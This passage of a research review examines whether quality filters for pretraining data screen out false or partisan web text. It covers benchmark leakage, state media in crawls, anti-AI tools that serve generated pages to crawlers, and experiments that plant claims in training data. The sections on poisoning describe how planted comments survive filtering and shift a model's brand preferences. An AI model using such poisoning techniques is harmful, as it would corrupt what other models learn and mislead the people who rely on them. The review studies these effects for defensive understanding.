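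All of this suggests that the filters work more by removing junk than by finding trustworthy text. Filtering out pages that resemble the ordinary web removes menus and adverts, and presumably some false claims. But a false physics lesson differs from an ordinary web page about as much as a true one does, so the filters would probably keep both.

### A test of quality that the filters fail

If the classifier's score measured quality in general, high-scoring text should be better training material for many purposes. Nait Saada and colleagues test this idea with a method they call data-conditioning. It compares a model trained on a clean collection of text with one trained on a dirty collection by measuring how well each predicts the dirty text. The clean collection passes if its model does at least as well as the other.

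If training were perfect, a model would learn to predict any kind of text best by training on that kind, so training on clean text instead could never do better. Real training is limited, and some text is so hard to learn from that a model improves faster by training on other text.

To see whether the test works, the researchers made text worse by shuffling the words in some documents, and they varied the share of documents they shuffled. Models trained on data with a smaller shuffled share generally did better on data with a larger share than models trained on that data did. The exception was models trained on data with no shuffling, which is understandable, since they had never seen shuffled text. The pattern largely held for models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

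They then replaced the shuffling scale with the scores of the OpenOrca classifier, and the pattern disappeared. Training on higher-scoring text did not generally help with lower-scoring text. When they divided the web into separate bands by score, models trained on the middle bands predicted the bottom 30% better than models trained on the bottom 30% itself. These models also predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5%, possibly because text in the middle bands was more varied.

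Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the score mainly reflects similarity of style or subject. A shuffled page is a worse version of the original, but a forum argument and a chatbot's answer are different kinds of text, so training a model on one doesn't necessarily help it with the other.

A filter can fail this demanding test and still be useful. Developers want models that answer questions, and few care how well a model predicts junk. The test also doesn't measure truth. A model trained only on correct physics should be worse at predicting pages of false physics than one trained on such pages, so even a perfect filter for truth might fail. The result is evidence against treating the score as a general scale from bad text to good, and a developer who treats it that way may set the threshold too high.

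The best threshold seems to depend on scale. In tests for the *Beam Model Technical Report*, small models did best with the top 15% of English web text and the largest models tested did best with the top 30%. Reflection kept 45% for the final model, which trained for much longer. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend in the best threshold as computation increased, but their models were much smaller. If large developers keep nearly half of the text that reaches the classifier, the classifier raises or lowers accuracy less than DCLM's 10% would suggest.

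### Selecting for style and selecting for content

Most quality scores mix style with content, which makes it hard to tell which one improves the model. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by selecting training text by four criteria, one at a time, and training a model on each selection.

Researchers showed GPT-3.5 pairs of texts and asked which one had the more polished and beautiful writing style, which contained more facts and trivia, which had more educational value, or which required more expertise to understand. It judged 250,000 pairs for each criterion. They used pairs because GPT-3.5's rankings agreed more with human opinion when it compared two texts than when it graded each one on a scale.

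A small model then converted the choices into a rating for each text. If two texts have ratings *a* and *b*, the method assumes that the judge prefers the second with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*a* − *b*)). If the ratings are equal, each text has an even chance of being preferred, and a text rated 2 points higher has an 88% chance.

Wettig and colleagues selected 30 billion tokens for each model from a corpus of 260 billion. They either took the top-rated documents or drew documents at random, with higher-rated documents more likely to be drawn. In the version of the random draw that favored high ratings less strongly, a document rated one standard deviation above another was about 65% more likely to be picked each time. They tested the models, which had 1.3 billion parameters, on ten benchmarks. A model trained on a purely random selection averaged 45.0.

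| Criterion | Change in average score, weighted draw | Change in average score, top-rated only |
|---|---|---|
| Educational value | +1.8 | −4.7 |
| Facts and trivia | +1.3 | −3.6 |
| Required expertise | +1.1 | −2.3 |
| Writing style | +0.1 | −2.3 |

Selecting for style made almost no difference to the benchmarks. The three content criteria all helped, and educational value improved the score on all ten benchmarks. Style did give the lowest perplexity on held-out text, but only slightly, at 8.90 compared with 8.91 to 8.93 for the other criteria and 8.96 for random selection.

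This is good news for the filters' defenders, since it suggests that their benefit doesn't come from polish. It also makes the style bias look like a plain cost. When a filter accepts a page because someone has rewritten it formally, the page gets in on a feature that, judging by these results, does little for the model. (Rewriting a page, as opposed to selecting a polished one, can still help, as Niklaus and colleagues found.)

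The experiment only partly separates educational value from style. The question about educational value included examples for GPT-3.5 to look for, such as "step-by-step reasoning, or questions and answers", which are partly matters of format. "Polished and beautiful" covers literary prose as well as academic prose, so the experiment didn't test the encyclopedic style that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rewards.

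None of the criteria concerned accuracy. The question about facts was which text contained more of them, with a preference for specific and obscure facts, so it measured fact density. The 1.3-point gain therefore shows that informative text is useful, but not that the selected text was more often true.

Taking only the top-rated documents did worse than random selection under every criterion. Selecting for educational value lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy by 18 points, although strict selection improved accuracy on the same benchmark in Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments. Strictness alone can't explain the difference, because 30 billion tokens out of 260 billion is 12%, slightly more than DCLM keeps. The top-rated documents may be a narrower kind of text. For example, Wettig and colleagues noticed that some highly rated documents were about schools and universities but didn't teach anything.

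They also tried selecting text for its similarity to a particular source, as Nait Saada and colleagues did later. The selection most similar to Wikipedia scored 2.0 points below random selection, and the one most similar to books scored 1.1 points below.

### Exam questions among the web pages

The benchmarks on which filtering improves scores consist largely of exam questions, and some filters are trained on text that resembles exam questions. Part of the gain could therefore come from the filters selecting practice material, or even the test questions themselves, which people copy onto websites.

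*Gaperon* describes a direct check in which four classifiers ranked 100,000 documents. The set mixed 99,965 ordinary documents from FineWeb with 35 benchmark items, each with its solution. Fifteen items came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ten from GPQA (difficult science questions).

DCLM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K item in its top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked them high, though less consistently. Gaperon's classifier, whose rubric covers general qualities such as clarity and accuracy, did not rank them especially high. In general, the classifiers known for selecting data that trains models efficiently ranked the test items highest.

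If a filter keeps only the top 5% of documents and all the leaked questions are among them, the questions become 20 times as common in the training text, or ten times as common with DCLM's threshold of 10%. The developers searched the training data of two generations of the OLMo model for MMLU questions and found 1% of them in the first and 24% in the second, which used DCLM's corpus. That count includes false matches, because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear on unrelated pages.

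Leaked questions nevertheless seem to explain little of the gain. Li and colleagues removed the MMLU questions and answers they found in their corpus and retrained the model. Its MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. When they did the same for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, the score rose from 77.9 to 78.4.

*Gaperon*'s results support the same conclusion. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions found in its training data than on the rest. An early version of Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on different data, had the same gap between those two sets of questions, so the matched questions may simply be easier. The developers also leaked test questions into the training data on purpose. Their model reached the average score of Qwen2-7B, a strong model of similar size, only when test material made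 up about 16% of the text in the last stage of training, far more than accidental leaks contribute.

Resemblance is harder to rule out than leakage, because removing the MMLU questions leaves thousands of other pages with the same subjects and layout. *Organize the Web* found that most of FineWeb-Edu's gain comes from its mix of topics and formats. Nait Saada and colleagues found that the best reference set for ARC-Easy was ARC-Easy itself, and that no reference set was best on every benchmark, as one would expect if each filter prepares a model for certain tests.

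Training on questions from some tests can also raise scores on others. After training on leaked test questions, Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model improved from 39% to as much as 56% on CareQA, a healthcare test that the developers had left out of those questions. Part of this gain may reflect real knowledge, since the leaked questions covered anatomy and other relevant subjects.

However, a filter can improve scores without favoring exam questions. In a small-scale comparison, a model trained on the top 10% of pages ranked by Gaperon's classifier scored about as well as one trained on FineWeb-Edu, on average across five benchmarks. Reflection's gain on ordinary web text also supports this.

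The full-size Gaperon models were less successful. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 52% on MMLU, compared with 63% for OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model. According to *Gaperon*, the developers had expected filtering for linguistic quality to lower benchmark scores, but not by this much, and they list several other choices that may have contributed. When Llama 3.3 judged continuations of unfinished texts, it often rated Gaperon's above those of models with better benchmark scores. However, a model from the same Llama family had supplied the quality labels for Gaperon's classifier, so the judge may favor the same kinds of text as the filter.

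A substantial part of the benchmark gain, especially for FineWeb-Edu, probably comes from the selected text resembling the tests. The gain is still useful, because a model trained on more science will answer science questions better, and people do ask models the kinds of questions that appear in exams. But a filter's lead on benchmarks overstates how much it would help with everything else.

### What the benchmarks reveal about truth

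The right answer to a science question is a true statement, so a model that scores higher on ARC-Easy can recognize more true statements about school science. If most of the pages a filter kept about the boiling point of water were wrong, models trained on them would tend to get that question wrong. The benchmark results are therefore evidence that popular filters don't fill the corpus with errors about the subjects tested.

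These improvements are weak evidence that the filters remove errors, because a model can improve simply by seeing more text on a subject. Suppose that FineWeb-Edu's classifier quadruples the share of science text in the corpus, and that 90% of the claims in that text are true both before and after filtering. The model then sees both true and false scientific claims about four times as often. It would probably answer more questions correctly because it would have seen more facts often enough to learn them, even though the text was no more accurate.

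Multiple-choice tests are also insensitive to errors that appear in only a minority of training pages. A model answers correctly if it assigns the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. If nine pages in ten give the right boiling point for a substance, the model will probably choose correctly, and raising that share to 99 in 100 may change nothing. A filter could remove most of the false pages on a subject, or let in twice as many, without changing the score.

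Some of the usual benchmarks barely depend on factual knowledge. Of the ten that Wettig and colleagues used, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick a plausible continuation, WinoGrande tests what a word such as "it" refers to, and BoolQ supplies a passage containing the answer. MMLU does test knowledge, but their model trained on randomly selected data scored 25.7% on it, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Even the 7-billion-parameter models in Li and colleagues' comparison of reference sets scored only between 24% and 29%, so those scores are little help in determining which reference set taught the most facts.

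Only one of the ten tasks, Natural Questions, required the model to produce a fact from memory. The model trained on randomly selected text answered 4.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 4.4% when text was selected for facts and trivia and 4.5% when it was selected for writing style. These differences are probably noise, so they give no sign that choosing text with more facts made the models better at recalling facts.

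The questions also concern settled knowledge that textbooks and encyclopedias repeat many times. Hardly any are about a small company's safety record, a local politician's vote or last month's news. The web may have only a few pages on such a topic, so one well-written false page can be a large share of what a model learns about it.

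## False and partisan text found in real crawls

Researchers have studied false text on the web by tracking text of known origin through the filters. Some of it comes from tools that generate errors on purpose, and this text is often plainly wrong. Some comes from news outlets that governments own or direct. Their articles are often partisan, but a partisan article can be entirely accurate.

### A service that generates errors

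Some opponents of AI companies run tools that serve generated pages to the crawlers that collect training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a November 2026 study from the German information security research center CISPA, examines three of these tools. One is Poison Fountain, a service whose text and code read normally but contain deliberate errors. One of its news reports describes a baseball game between the Kansas City Royals and the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist.

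The researchers collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026, and three members of the team read 322 of them, about half text and half code. They looked for false facts, broken logic, software functions that don't exist and real functions used wrongly. They found at least one such defect in 68.0% of the documents. The three readers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92. (Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree.)

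Of the 158 text documents, 69.6% were defective, but only 41.8% stated a fabricated fact. Broken logic was more common, at 62.7%. It includes scrambled phrases such as "serves success, your not your comfort", which make no claim that could be true or false.

As far as outsiders can tell, very little of this material has reached training data. Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain's feed between January and June 2026. FineWeb can't contain any, because its crawls end in June 2025, before the service launched. The researchers found one page from another tool, Nepenthes, in two FineWeb crawls that hold more than 443 million documents. Commercial developers run their own crawlers and don't publish what they collect.

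### What the pipelines kept

The researchers rebuilt four published filtering pipelines and ran the service's output through them. The code pipeline, from the open programming model StarCoder2, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Chance could easily produce a gap that small with samples of about 1,000 and 2,000 files. Of the audited code files that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same as the 66.5% before filtering.

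This pipeline has no quality classifier. It removes copies, automatically generated files and files with an odd layout, so it was unlikely to catch a logic error. The result is also hypothetical, because StarCoder2's training code comes from repositories, not web pages.

Text went through the pipelines of FineWeb, DCLM and C4, an older web corpus. Only DCLM's includes a learned quality classifier.

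| Share of documents kept | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered crawl, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered crawl, English pages only | 33.2% | 46.8% | not given |

All three pipelines drop non-English pages, so ordinary English pages are a fairer comparison for Poison Fountain's text than all pages. FineWeb's pipeline kept Poison Fountain's text less than half as often as it kept ordinary English pages, while C4's kept the text slightly more often than those pages.

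Genre explains FineWeb's lower rate better than error detection does. When the researchers sorted 50 of the text documents by genre, 41 were technical documentation and seven were news. They then tested 2,000 pages of real documentation, similar in length, from seven open-source projects. FineWeb's pipeline kept 0.3% of those pages and 1.6% of Poison Fountain's imitation documentation. One rule about the form of the text accounts for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain's text, and it also removes the real documentation. C4's pipeline doesn't include that rule and keeps about half of both.

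FineWeb's pipeline kept 23 of the 110 audited text documents with defects (21%) and four of the 48 in which the readers found none (8%). With only 27 documents kept, the difference could be chance. It could also reflect genre, since the pipeline hardly ever keeps documentation, which may contain fewer errors than the other documents. These counts give no sign that the pipeline keeps sound text at a higher rate than defective text.

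In three published attacks on language models, each poisoned document has a clean counterpart, so the two can be compared without differences in genre affecting the result. Survival rates for poisoned and clean documents never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. However, these attacks mostly work through hidden triggers or harmful answers, so the results are weaker evidence about how filters treat false claims.

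### Why DCLM's classifier and pipeline disagree

When the researchers also scored text with DCLM's classifier alone, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text was above the threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. The full pipeline kept only 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text, or about one document out of 968.

Both figures can be right because the classifier runs last, after the rules have removed most of the documentation, including many documents that the classifier would have accepted. But FineWeb's pipeline includes the same decisive rule and still kept 13.0%, so DCLM's other steps must have removed nearly everything that was left.

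The classifier probably did much of the filtering, but not because it recognized errors. DCLM's pipeline is very strict with ordinary prose and kept only 1.2% of pages sampled from FineWeb, which had already passed similar rules. The remaining Poison Fountain text, such as the news reports, would have been just as unlikely to pass if every word had been true.

Genre may also explain why so much of the text scored above the threshold. Documentation resembles the instructions and explanations in DCLM's reference set more than the average web page does. The 42.6% figure shows that a document full of errors can score well, but not that the classifier favors errors. To test whether the errors affected the scores, the researchers would have to compare the classifier's scores for false and real documentation.

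Other scores follow a similar pattern. The text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb pages, so a perplexity filter would be more likely to keep it. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave it an average score of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 for FineWeb pages. Both averages are far below the usual threshold of 3, so they are a poor guide to how many documents would pass.

The order of the steps matters for other corpora too. Nemotron-CC uses DCLM's classifier as one of its three classifiers and exempts high-scoring text from the rule-based filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* doesn't test that pipeline, but the classifier's pass rate might be a better guide to how much text gets through it than DCLM's 0.1%. A developer who relaxes the rules to keep real documentation may also let in false documentation.

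### Text that makes no sense

The study's other two tools, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are meant to waste crawlers' time with endless generated pages. Nepenthes builds its text with a Markov chain, which picks each word based on the few before it, so the text looks normal for a few words at a time but makes no sense as a whole. In one example, something about the Red Sox and the Dutch "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas".

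Filters handle this kind of text much better. The three text pipelines kept between 2.0% and 6.7% of the Nepenthes pages, and in DCLM's pipeline the classifier removed most of them. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of the pages from a Markov-chain site that a blogger had built, and C4's kept 63.6%. DCLM's classifier rejected pages from that site that the rules had accepted. When the researchers generated a larger set of similar pages, it rejected all of them.

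This favors learned classifiers, since the rules alone would have let the blogger's pages through. It is weaker evidence that the classifier can detect nonsense, because it also rejects most ordinary English pages, and Nepenthes pages passed at about the same rate. A fastText classifier uses only words and short sequences, which a Markov chain largely copies from its source text. The larger set drew on 19th-century scientific prose, so the classifier may have been rejecting old-fashioned vocabulary.

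The results for Iocaine support this interpretation. Its pages contain titles, links and strings of words, but no article. When the researchers ran DCLM's classifier directly on these pages, 89.7% scored above its threshold, about twice the share for Poison Fountain's fluent text. In the full pipeline, the language filter and the rules removed all of the pages before they reached the classifier. Crude rules and learned classifiers seem to catch different kinds of bad text.

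### Whether language models notice the errors

A teacher model that looks for errors may not solve the problem. The CISPA researchers tested six language models on the 322 audited documents, giving them the same definitions and examples as the human readers. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.57, far below the 0.92 among the readers.

Some models judged about as many documents defective as the readers did, but disagreed with them about which ones. GPT-5.4-mini judged 64.6% of the documents defective and the readers 68.0%, but their agreement on individual documents, measured by kappa, was only 0.48. A developer who checked only the overall defect rate would have thought the model accurate.

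The models agreed more closely with people on false facts and nonexistent functions, which can appear in a single line. They missed more of the broken logic and misused functions, which readers often notice only by following the whole document. These results are mildly encouraging for filters that target false facts, although a short list of fabricated names and versions is a fairly easy test of factual knowledge.

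The six models weren't the strongest available in late 2026, and the researchers didn't tune the prompt, so better results are probably possible. But existing corpora were built without stronger models. FineWeb-Edu's teacher, Llama 3, is older than all six.

### How much of the web is state media

Governments produce far more text than hobbyists who set traps for crawlers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for pages from state media and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. About half are repeats, because both corpora can include the same page from several crawls.

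State media ranges from independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, to outlets whose content the government controls, such as Russia's RT. Li, Haider and colleagues took their labels from State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets on funding, ownership and editorial control. They did not judge whether any outlet is truthful.

The table shows state media's share of all pages in several languages. The last column multiplies the two before it.

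| Language | Pages from state media | Part of these from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% | 5.2% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |

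Outlets labeled as government-controlled account for 10.4 percentage points of the 17.8% for Uyghur. The rest comes from outlets with no label, so the share from controlled outlets could be between 10.4% and 17.8%. Even at the lower figure, a model learns a substantial part of its Uyghur from government-controlled outlets. In Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, a similar overall share comes entirely from independent broadcasters.

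State media makes up only 0.2–0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of these state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025, but their share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%, because state media's total share fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to independent publishers blocking crawlers. The figures depend on labels from 2025, which count the American broadcaster Voice of America as controlled. With labels from 2022, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rises from 33% to 82%.

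Counts like these miss propaganda sites that no state officially runs. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the pro-Russian Pravda network alone published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The model's developers excluded the network's domains.

### From Chinese state media to model answers

Searching by website also misses text that other sites have copied. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched by wording instead in *State media control influences large language models*. They started with about 730,000 Chinese articles. Most were newspaper articles published from government scripts, and the rest came from an official app for studying Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a cleaned corpus derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word runs with these articles.

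About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. This may help explain why Li, Haider and colleagues found that state media supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, although the two studies used different corpora and definitions. A filter based on source reliability would miss most of the copies unless it also rated the sites that reposted them.

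Waight and colleagues next tested whether commercial models had learned this text by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text. Some of the state's wording evidently got through whatever filters the developers used.

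To test how such text affects a model, the researchers further pretrained Llama 2 13B, an open model, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary web pages. They then used GPT-4o to compare each new model's answers about China with the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o rated the new model's answers more favorable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favorable, but by less.

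The comparison with other state-controlled news suggests that the effect doesn't come only from the subject matter. The size of the effect is harder to apply to commercial models, because Llama 2 had been trained on very little Chinese and the articles were added at the end of its training, when new text tends to have more influence. In ordinary pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among much more text.

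Commercial models show the expected pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They chose the Chinese answer as more favorable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions that weren't about China. The researchers also tested four models on 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their national language. Answers in the local language tended to be more favorable to governments that allow less press freedom. The researchers report replicating both patterns with the newest models at publication.

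These comparisons between languages can't isolate the effect of state media. People who write in Chinese may view China more favorably for other reasons, and the state censors criticism as well as publishing praise. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media explains the combined results better than the alternatives do. The training experiment makes their explanation plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between languages in commercial models comes from state-written text.

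### Partisan answers and false answers

Waight and colleagues measured whether answers were favorable, not whether they were accurate. Some favorable answers are hard to defend as fact. For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on scripted news answered that it is a democracy. But a favorable answer can also be entirely true, for instance if it describes economic growth and leaves out everything else.

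Li, Haider and colleagues found two kinds of slant in Russian and Ukrainian coverage of Crimea. The first was incompatible accounts of the same event. Russian outlets wrote that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. The second was selective emphasis. Russian coverage of the bridge that Russia built to Crimea focused on technical specifications and construction milestones. Even if every figure in those articles were correct, a model trained on them would learn little about the dispute over the territory.

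In a separate experiment, models read state-media articles before answering questions about disputed territories. Their agreement with Wikipedia on who controls a territory fell in eight of 16 settings, rose in two and stayed about the same in six. Reading Wikipedia articles raised agreement in seven of eight settings, which is unsurprising because the answers were also checked against Wikipedia. The experiment shows how models use documents supplied with a question, which may differ from what they learn in pretraining.

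A perfect filter for factual accuracy would therefore remove only some partisan text. Removing all partisan text would also discard many accurate reports, and in languages such as Uyghur it could discard much of the available writing.

### Partisan text after a learned filter

The state-media shares come from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, which were filtered by rules and deduplicated but not filtered by a classifier such as FineWeb-Edu's. Filtering with such a classifier could raise or lower these shares.

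For English, changes in the share of news articles are a rough guide to how filtering affects state media. In Wettig and colleagues' audit, FineWeb-Edu's classifier reduced the share of news articles by about a quarter, and DCLM's reduced it by more than half. If the classifiers treat state media like other news, its share would fall by similar amounts. However, both classifiers increased the share of political text, which state outlets produce in large quantities.

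Stronger filtering appears to have a modest effect on partisan text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used language models to label samples of several corpora as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 4.51% |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 6.21% |
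| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 6.01% |
| Dolmino 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 4.91% |

Olmo 3 is trained on Dolma 3 and then on Dolmino 3, a smaller, more heavily filtered collection. Dolmino 3's share of partisan documents is about a fifth lower than Dolma 3's, and the balance between left and right is nearly the same. But RefinedWeb, which is filtered with rules, has the lowest share of the corpora compared, so corpora filtered with a learned classifier don't reliably contain less partisan text. The corpora also draw on different sources, and in a test on American news, the labeling models missed many partisan articles, especially left-leaning ones.

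Ceron and colleagues also compared the corpora's positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, with those of models trained on them, and found a close correlation (0.88). Even a small share of partisan documents may therefore matter, because most of the neutral documents aren't about politics and contain little to counterbalance it.

Researchers could directly measure how a learned filter affects state media in English. Li, Haider and colleagues have published their list of state-media pages in FineWeb. Checking which of those pages are still in FineWeb-Edu would show what share the filter kept from controlled outlets and from independent ones, without requiring researchers to train a model or check facts.

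## Experiments that train models on false text

False text that passes a filter does harm only if a model learns from it. Researchers have tested how much models learn from false text by planting claims in training data and by training models on right and wrong answers to the same questions.

### Planted comments about brands

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated spreading claims through the comment sections of ordinary websites. They replaced the comments in stored copies of crawled pages with short texts, then ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. The filters kept 5.5% of pages with inserted comments and 7.2% of pages with their natural comments. Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant, so the content of the comments hardly affected whether a page passed.

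There was little inserted text for the filters to detect, since the insertions averaged about 38 words and Dolma 3's quality classifier scores the page as a whole. The rules and the language filter first removed about 88% of the pages, probably more because of the rest of the page than the inserted text. The classifier then passed 47% of the pages that reached it.

The 5.5% covers only pages whose comments survived text extraction. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages, and extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted texts. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, the estimated chance that a claim aimed at a random crawled page would end up in the training corpus. It is not an estimate of how much planted text existing corpora contain.

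Rewriting pages doesn't reliably remove false claims either. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote pages in the style of Wikipedia, 65% of the planted claims remained. Many false claims probably survive in Nemotron-CC's rewritten pages too.

Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on Dolma 3 web text mixed with a little planted text that favored Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favoring the promoted brand than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points higher this rate was than in a model trained without planted text. Instruction tuning is later training on example requests and answers, which here contained no planted text.

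| Parameters | Planted text is 0.001% of tokens | Planted text is 0.1% of tokens | The 0.1% model after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Every model shifted toward the planted preference. At the lowest dose, 0.001% of the training text, the larger models shifted more. But they also trained on more text, so that share was about 520,000 tokens for the largest model and 26,000 for the smallest.

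Instruction tuning removed 60% of the shift in the smallest model and 86% in the largest. If that trend continues, planted preferences might barely show in commercial chatbots, which are far larger. But the figures after tuning come from only 20 test questions per pair of brands, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

The experiment has other limits. Whether Citroën makes the more comfortable car is partly a matter of taste, so a model can shift toward Citroën without getting a fact wrong. The experiment only simulated inserting the comments, and real websites may block or delete some of them. It tested only Dolma 3's filters.

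In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that planted text making up 0.1% of the training data can have effects that last through later training, including a bias toward wrong answers in factual comparisons. Unnatural-looking text is easier to filter out. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted documents made of barely connected words, and an NVIDIA quality classifier rated every one of them low quality.

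### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

Planted claims usually compete with true ones, because the web often contains both. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested which ones a model favors when both appear equally often in its training data. The main corpora contain 5,000 mathematics problems, covering arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one in the same format, so style does not indicate which is right.

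In one corpus, each wrong solution contains a random mistake, while in the other, all wrong solutions to one type of problem follow the same false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c*.

Comparing the probability a model gives the right solution with the probability it gives one wrong solution favors the right one, even when the model has no preference for truth. Suppose a mistake could take 12 forms, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are right. It gives the right solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The right solution is therefore more probable in every comparison, although the model is only matching the frequencies in its training text.

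Krestnikov's measure avoids this problem by adding up every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))

A model that matches frequencies scores exactly 0.5, however many forms the errors can take. A score clearly above 0.5 indicates a preference for the correct solution.

| Parameters | Scattered errors: right solution beats one wrong solution | Scattered errors: share | Consistent errors: share |
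|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With scattered errors, the largest of these models gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, which is a real preference but a much smaller one than 87.4% suggests. With consistent errors, no model gave the correct solution more than half of the probability. Its share was slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. For solutions of equal length, the correct solution's share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

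Small models spread some of their probability over wrong solutions that never appeared in training, so their low shares for scattered errors don't mean that they preferred mistakes. Even on a similar corpus with no errors, the smallest model gave correct solutions a share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model.

The contrast also appeared in larger models of a newer design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. On unseen problems, they gave the correct solution 54.5% to 56.8% of the time after training on scattered errors, and 49.3% to 50.7% of the time after training on consistent ones. The tendency to give correct solutions didn't grow with model size, although these models trained only briefly.

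### Why scattered errors are harder to learn

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Correct solutions to one type of problem all follow the same procedure, so each example helps the model predict the others. A random error doesn't follow from anything in the problem, so a model can memorize it, but that won't help it predict the next one. A false rule is also a procedure, so each example of it does help the model predict the others.

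Krestnikov tested this explanation by making varied errors predictable. The last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten numbers the program added to a product. After training on these errors, the larger models gave the correct solution a share of only 43.1% to 44.7%. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which made the pattern harder to learn, the share was higher, at 47.6% to 49.2%.

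The models still gave the correct solution about twice the probability of the specific wrong one that followed the pattern, so a share below 50% doesn't prove that they had come to prefer the false system. They may just have become less sure of their arithmetic.

Some consistent errors evidently do lose to the truth. In another experiment, the false rule always added the same number to the first product, which is about as consistent as an error can be. The correct solution still prevailed, at 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model and 62.6% in the smallest. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

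The "compression" in the paper's title refers to Krestnikov's explanation in the first version, which was that models favor truth because it compresses better. A rule takes less space to store than a list of unrelated mistakes. If this explanation were right, the correct share should rise when a false rule takes more space to store. But when Krestnikov increased the number of constants in a false rule from one to 64, the correct share in the 86-million-parameter model did not rise. In the current version, Krestnikov withdraws the claim and treats compression only as a motivation for the experiments.

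### Wrong answers that disagree with each other

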